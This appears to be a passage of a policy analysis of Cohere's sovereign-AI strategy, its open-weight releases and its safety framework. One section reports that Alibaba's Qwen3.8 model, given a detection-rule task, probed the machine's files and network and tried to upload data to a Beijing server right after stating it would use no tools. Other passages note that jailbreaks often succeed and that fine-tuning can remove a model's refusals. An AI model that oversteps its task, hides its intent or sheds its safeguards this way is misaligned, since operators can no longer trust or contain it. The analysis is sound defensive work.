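Germany and Canada have acted on a version of this argument. In February 2026 they signed a joint declaration on AI and launched what they called a sovereign technology alliance. On 24 April, with the support of both governments, Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German company based in Heidelberg. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Schwarz Group, Aleph Alpha's main investor and the owner of Lidl supermarkets, committed US$600 million to the merged company's next funding round. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies signed the final agreement on 16 September.

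The most useful part for customers may be STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service, where the merged company will run some of its technology. A German bank that can't manage its own GPUs could rent them from a German company, and American authorities would have much less power over the provider. Schwarz is also building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

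The merger does less for Germany's ability to train models. In mid-2024, Aleph Alpha stopped building its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on, and turned to software for using such models. Cohere's shareholders will reportedly get 90% of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's 10%, so this is closer to a takeover than a merger of equals. Cohere plans headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg, which would keep some expertise in Germany. The deal still needed regulatory approval in September and had not closed by 5 October, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*.

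Canada first funded computing for Cohere. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised up to C$240 million for a C$725 million Cohere project, to be housed in a new Canadian data centre. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion for shares in the company. Cohere (2026) announced the first part of the wider funding round the same day, with a target of C$7 billion. The other investors include Nvidia, Schwarz and the Canadian telecommunications company Bell.

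The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists Cohere's commitments in return for the investment. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing there. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, invest in Canadian research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports.

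These conditions protect Canada's economic interest better than they protect customers. More computing in Canada would help Canadian organisations that want Cohere to host a model. But the published list doesn't include a promise to keep supplying customers during a dispute. It doesn't rule out foreign ownership either, since a foreign buyer could own a company incorporated and headquartered in Canada. Cohere did say in April that it would remain Canadian-owned, and the government may have secured that in unpublished terms.

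### Objections to the Canadian deal

Those unpublished terms are one of the main complaints. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reports that venture capitalists were still asking what milestones Cohere has to meet and what control the government gets. The size of the stake alone won't give the government much control. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) puts Cohere's valuation at $36 billion, at which C$1.6 billion would buy less than 5%. Any real control would have to come from special rights, such as a veto over a sale. A foreign government considering Cohere for sensitive work has good reason to ask whether Canada holds such rights.

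Scott also describes policy specialists who doubt that the government should choose which companies to back. The commitment is probably the largest federal investment ever in the shares of a single private technology company, and nearly as large as the sum Ottawa recently promised to the whole Canadian venture capital industry. The stake would look much less wise if a cheaper or better model made Cohere's products unattractive.

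*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) quotes Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada, who complains that the federal government is coming to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same firms. The government supports the value of its own shares when it chooses Cohere for a ministry, and reduces that value when it fines the company. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, defends the investment as a way to stop promising companies from leaving the country. That is a reasonable case for investing, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. Assigning procurement, regulation and the shareholding to separate officials would help, as would open competition for contracts.

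Cohere's private investors are a milder concern of the same kind. Nvidia owns part of Cohere and makes the chips Cohere's customers need, and Schwarz is both an investor and a cloud provider. This doesn't prove that Cohere will favour either company, but a customer that wants to use another chip or cloud should check before signing that Cohere supports it.

### European rules on ownership

The European Union may soon make ownership a formal test of sovereignty. Its draft Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four tiers of sovereignty for sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts. Stan reports that the top tier would require EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the law of non-EU countries. A Canadian-owned company, 90% held by Cohere's current shareholders, would struggle to meet those requirements, even with a second headquarters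 in Berlin.

Cohere's best reply is to separate the model from the company that runs it. If a German agency ran a licensed copy on STACKIT, a European company would operate the machines and Cohere would have no access to the data. Whether that is enough depends on whether the final rules apply to the cloud operator, the model's developer or both. Cohere (2026) has also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" as part of the merger, but safeguards are not the same as ownership. A public buyer would be unwise to assume that Cohere qualifies for the top tier.

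European governments already care who owns their technology suppliers. In May 2026 the Dutch investment-screening office blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that runs the Netherlands' digital identity system. It did so even though the deal was worth only about €100 million and the servers would presumably have stayed where they were.

### Mistral and open weights

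A European buyer could choose Mistral, a Paris company that also offers models customers can run themselves. Nolan names it and Cohere among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, so it is unlikely to disappear soon. Because it is based in France, the next version of its model would come under EU law, although a buyer aiming for the top tier would still have to check who owns Mistral's shares. Mistral also needs advanced chips, so choosing it would not remove that dependence. For a Canadian buyer, Mistral would be the foreign supplier.

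Open weights under a permissive licence, such as those of Command A+, best protect a customer against losing a model, because the right to use them doesn't depend on a subscription. The customer gets no promise of updates or support, but it can switch to another developer's open model without buying a new licence. For an organisation with good engineers, open weights protect access better than Cohere's paid contract does.

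Cohere argues that open-weight models carry a risk of their own. On 26 October 2026 it published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which disputes the belief that a company's data can't leave its own servers if it runs the model there. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Users had downloaded it more than three million times since August, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

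Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the model instead ran commands to list a temporary folder, look for file-transfer tools and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test system had no outside connection.

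The incident is worrying, but it is weak evidence of spying. The string contained no real data. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal detection rule when Cohere ran it again. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers think it was more likely left over from training. Alibaba had not commented by the next day. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst nevertheless said of Qwen models in general that they "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

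Cohere has an obvious commercial interest in this warning. It says in its post that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year before March 2026. A company that is content with a free Qwen model may never pay for a Cohere licence. Cohere's position is a little awkward, because its Model Vault service hosts Alibaba models for paying customers.

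The practical lesson still holds, and it isn't limited to Chinese models. Weights on a disk can't send data, but a model can if the customer lets it run commands on a machine that can reach the internet. A rare fault matters more to a company whose agents make millions of calls, and nobody can yet inspect any model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour. A bank should therefore block all outgoing connections that its agents don't need, and log the attempts, whether the model comes from Alibaba or Cohere.

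## What more copies mean for misuse and control

When a bank runs its own copy of a model, Cohere gives up control of that copy. The bank benefits from this independence, but Cohere has fewer ways to respond if a bank employee uses the model to write malware or if someone steals the weights and posts them online.

### What the developer can still do

Every request to Cohere's own API passes through machines that Cohere runs, so Cohere can read the request, refuse it, or answer it with a corrected model. Once the weights are on someone else's machines, Cohere needs the cooperation of whoever runs those machines to do any of these things.

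| Power | Cohere's API | Licensed copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Cohere can check requests | The customer can; Cohere depends on reports and inspections | Nobody can, unless the user goes through a hosting company |
| Block a user | Cohere closes the account | The customer blocks the employee; Cohere can end the licence | Nobody can, with the same exception |
| Fix a fault everywhere | Cohere changes its own system | Each customer has to install the update | Old copies stay in use |
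| Withdraw the model | Cohere stops serving it | The contract requires deletion, but Cohere can't carry it out remotely | Cohere can only stop offering the download |
| Prevent retraining that strips safeguards | Cohere decides whether to offer fine-tuning | The contract restricts it, but the customer has the means | Apache 2.0 permits it |

Monitoring matters because the refusals that developers train into models are unreliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. A developer that runs the model can notice the failed attempts and close the account. On a private copy, only the customer's logs would show those attempts. A person running open weights at home can keep trying.

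Cohere's safety policy, the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (February 2025), says the company looks for malicious prompts where it has "direct visibility" and revokes access from accounts that abuse its systems. Cohere expects customers who deploy privately or use another company's managed platform to do their own monitoring. A bank that runs the model itself therefore needs its security team to do this monitoring, which many buyers may assume comes with the model.

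Cohere's power to withdraw a model also depends on where the weights are. On 4 April 2026 Cohere retired five older models, and requests to them now fail. But Cohere had released the weights of one of them, the multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B, for download, and anyone who kept a copy can still run it.

Retraining is the hardest problem to solve after release. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, warns that nobody can contain open weights once they are released, and that others can fine-tune them to get around the safeguards. A bank with a licensed copy could also fine-tune it this way. That would probably breach the bank's contract, but Cohere could not see it happen.

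A licence restores some control, because Cohere knows who the customer is. It can turn down a suspicious buyer, inspect a customer's use and sue over a breach. The bank knows its employees, can log what they ask and can fire anyone who uses the model to write malware. These controls are absent when someone downloads a model anonymously. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

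These controls work best on customers that have a reputation to protect and must obey courts. They would do little to stop a government that decided to use an isolated copy for repression. Cohere gives ten days' notice before an inspection, which would give a dishonest customer plenty of time to delete its logs.

### The chance that a copy leaks

A thief who wants to publish a model needs only one copy. Suppose n sites hold the weights and each has a chance p of losing them in a given year. One site keeps them safe with probability 1 − p. If the sites are independent, all n keep them safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

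chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% yearly chance at each of 50 sites, the result is about 39%. Over five years it rises to 92%.

| Sites with the weights | 0.1% a year at each site | 1% a year at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |

These inputs are invented. Cohere has about 300 customers but doesn't publish how many hold weights, and nobody has good data on how often such customers lose them. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how quickly small risks add up. It also shows how much security matters, since cutting the risk at each of 50 sites from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total from 39% to 5%.

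The sites aren't really independent either. They run the same container images, and several may use the same cloud company or integrator. If the only danger were a single flaw in Cohere's container, with a 1% chance that an attacker found it and used it to steal from every site, the chance of at least one loss would be 1% instead of 39%. But a shared flaw is worth more to attackers, so they would look harder for it, and the 1% might be too low.

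Sites also differ in risk. If 49 careful banks each have a 0.1% risk and one careless reseller has a 20% risk, the combined risk is about 24%, and most of it comes from the reseller. Cohere would reduce the danger more by turning that reseller away than by improving security at every bank.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found commitments on weight security in 11 of them, including Cohere's. In its framework, Cohere names model theft as a risk and describes controls such as multifactor authentication, access that expires after a task, and tighter limits on unreleased weights. These controls apply to Cohere's own systems and don't protect the bank's copy.

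A model is also easy to carry. The 4-bit version of a model the size of Command A+ takes up at least 109 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive. An intruder could copy it out over a one-gigabit connection in about 15 minutes. A customer can make this much harder by limiting how much data the model's machines can send out and by requiring two people to approve any copying of the files. Encrypting the weights, as Google does, would help more, but would make the customer somewhat less independent.

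### The Mistral leak

A model made by Mistral, Cohere's French competitor, leaked through a customer in January 2024. Around 28 January, a user called Miqu Dev posted the model on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared the same day on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. On one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model by most measures. Users soon suspected that Mistral had made it.

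Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file.

The watermark didn't stop anyone from using the model. A researcher soon shared a version in the uncompressed format, which is easier to retrain. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most early tests. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that the poster take the files down.

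Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old and Mistral already had better ones. A single case is also weak evidence of how often leaks happen, but it shows that a leak needn't involve a hacker. One of the customer's employees leaked the model even though Mistral knew who the customer was, had presumably agreed terms with them and had marked the file.

### Cohere's safety framework

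Cohere published its framework to meet a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Cohere (2025) introduced it with the words "We are not focused on speculative risks". The framework covers malicious use, such as writing malware or child sexual abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code or a biased summary of a job applicant's CV. At the start of December 2026, Cohere's website still presented the first version.

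In its framework, Cohere rates each harm by its likelihood and severity in a business setting. It considers discriminatory outcomes in hiring highly likely. It rates malware as potentially very severe but unlikely, because employers typically control what staff may do with company systems. That reasoning is sensible for a bank, but Cohere acknowledges that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The reasoning fails completely for a stolen copy or an open download, because no employer is watching the person who runs it. Since writing the framework, Cohere has released its flagship model as an open download.

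Cohere is sceptical of the capability thresholds that many competitors use to guard against catastrophic misuse. Those companies promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Cohere argues that research on such dangers is immature. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but leave out the other steps an attacker must take, and don't systematically compare models with the internet.

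The objection had some force in February 2025, but it is a reason to improve the tests rather than abandon them. OpenAI's threshold, which METR quotes, already compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, including the internet. Anthropic has measured in trials how much a model helps novices. A company that doubts these methods could publish better ones, or at least report how its own model performs.

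Cohere instead considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This is a weak standard for models that are getting more capable. According to Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026), the new model scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of difficult command-line tasks, up from 3% for its predecessor, Command A Reasoning. Under the framework, this counts only as an improvement, even though the same skill could help someone break into a network. None of the benchmarks in the launch post was designed to measure help with weapons or cyberattacks.

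Outside reviewers have rated Cohere's safety framework poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic came first with only 34%. By METR's count, Cohere's framework has four of the nine elements common to such policies, fewer than any other company's. It has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development or deployment.

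Both reviews assess what companies wrote down, so Cohere may do more in practice, including more testing, than its score suggests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) marked Cohere down because its reported evaluations covered toxicity and bias but not severe risks such as chemical weapons or child safety. That judgement rests on a 2024 Cohere document. The later framework describes testing for child sexual abuse material, but still nothing comparable for weapons.

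A low score matters more because Cohere gives its main model to everyone, rather than selling only to banks that monitor their staff.

### From non-commercial weights to Apache 2.0

Cohere had earlier released the weights of Command R (in 2024) and Command A (in 2025) for anyone to download for non-commercial use, under a Creative Commons licence with an added acceptable-use policy. Researchers could study and modify the models, but a bank couldn't use them in its business without paying. The licence ended automatically for anyone who broke its terms, but Cohere couldn't revoke it for other existing users, even if it stopped offering the files.

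On 20 May 2026 Cohere (2026) released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, advertising "no licensing restrictions". Apache 2.0 does require people who pass on the model to keep certain notices, but it allows commercial use and modification and has no acceptable-use policy. Criminals would have ignored such a policy, but Cohere could have used the old licence to ask a website to remove a version retrained for abuse. It now has little basis in copyright for doing so.

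Cohere calls Command A+ open source, but many researchers, including Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*, reserve that term for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Outsiders can check less without that data and code, and Cohere's promise of "zero hidden backdoors" is no easier to verify than the same promise from Alibaba would be.

Cohere applies its Usage Policy and commercial terms to copies of the released model that it deploys, but only Apache 2.0 to copies that people download. A bank that pays Cohere for service and support therefore accepts more restrictions than if it had downloaded the same model for free.

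In about June 2026, the model card from Cohere Labs showed 86,408 downloads in a month for the 4-bit version of the free model alone. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller, but very likely still far larger than Cohere's 300 customers.

Leaks of Command A+ no longer make the model easier to misuse, because anyone can already download it. If a bank fine-tuned its licensed copy on loan files and an employee posted that copy online, someone might be able to extract confidential details from it. That would hurt the bank and its borrowers, but it wouldn't make the model more dangerous.

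Cohere has not released all of its newer models as openly as Command A+. North Small Translate, a later translation model of the same size, has a non-commercial licence. But in December 2026 Cohere released its speech recognition model, Transcribe 2, under Apache 2.0.

| Product | What the public can get |
|---|---|
| Command A+, North Mini Code, Transcribe 2 | Weights, for any lawful use |
| Command R, Command A, North Small Translate | Weights, for non-commercial use |
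| Embed 5, Rerank 5, Parse | No weights; access through Cohere or a cloud company |
| North, Compass | No free copy; Cohere sells the software |

Embed and Rerank help a company search its documents, and Parse turns scanned pages into text. A thief who stole them would cost Cohere sales but would gain little help with an attack, since none of them can plan one or write malicious code. Cohere has released the models with the most potential for misuse and kept back some of the least dangerous. This makes commercial sense because customers who run Command A+ for free may still pay for better search, for North, or for Model Vault if they don't want to manage GPUs. Private deployment customers also get Cohere's engineers and patched containers.

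### Does Cohere add to the risk?

Someone who wants an open model for a cyberattack has little reason to choose Command A+. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a 1 September ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists none from Cohere through August 2026.

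Other open models have also shown dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Withdrawing Command A+ would not take that ability away from anyone. On this evidence, its release probably added little to the risk of serious misuse by the end of 2026.

The case was less clear in May, when Cohere said that Command A+, which scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, outperformed other leading open models. If so, it gave the public something new, at least for a while. General rankings can also miss particular dangers. Command A+ works in 48 languages and runs on two GPUs, so it might suit a fraudster targeting Maltese speakers better than a stronger model that needs a rack of machines. Cohere could settle much of this by testing Command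 A+ against other open models on harmful tasks and publishing the results.

If every developer uses this argument, each can excuse a new release by pointing to the previous one, and the total risk still grows. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Cohere isn't leading that process, but a company that releases a model slightly better than the existing open ones raises the baseline for the next release.

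The argument fails for a frontier model, because no equally capable model is available to download. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer on tasks unlike those in public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

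A leak of a frontier model would therefore give attackers its capabilities four months early. Defenders can otherwise use that time to find and repair weaknesses first, with the best models. A leaked copy of Mythos 5, for example, would have ended the head start that Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners.

A frontier developer could sell private copies, but it would need far better security than Cohere needs for Command A+. If 50 independent sites each held a copy, keeping the yearly chance of any leak at 1% would require each site to keep its yearly risk to about 0.02%, or one leak in 5,000 years. Few banks could credibly promise that for files their administrators can copy, so the developer would probably have to encrypt the weights or sell to far fewer customers.
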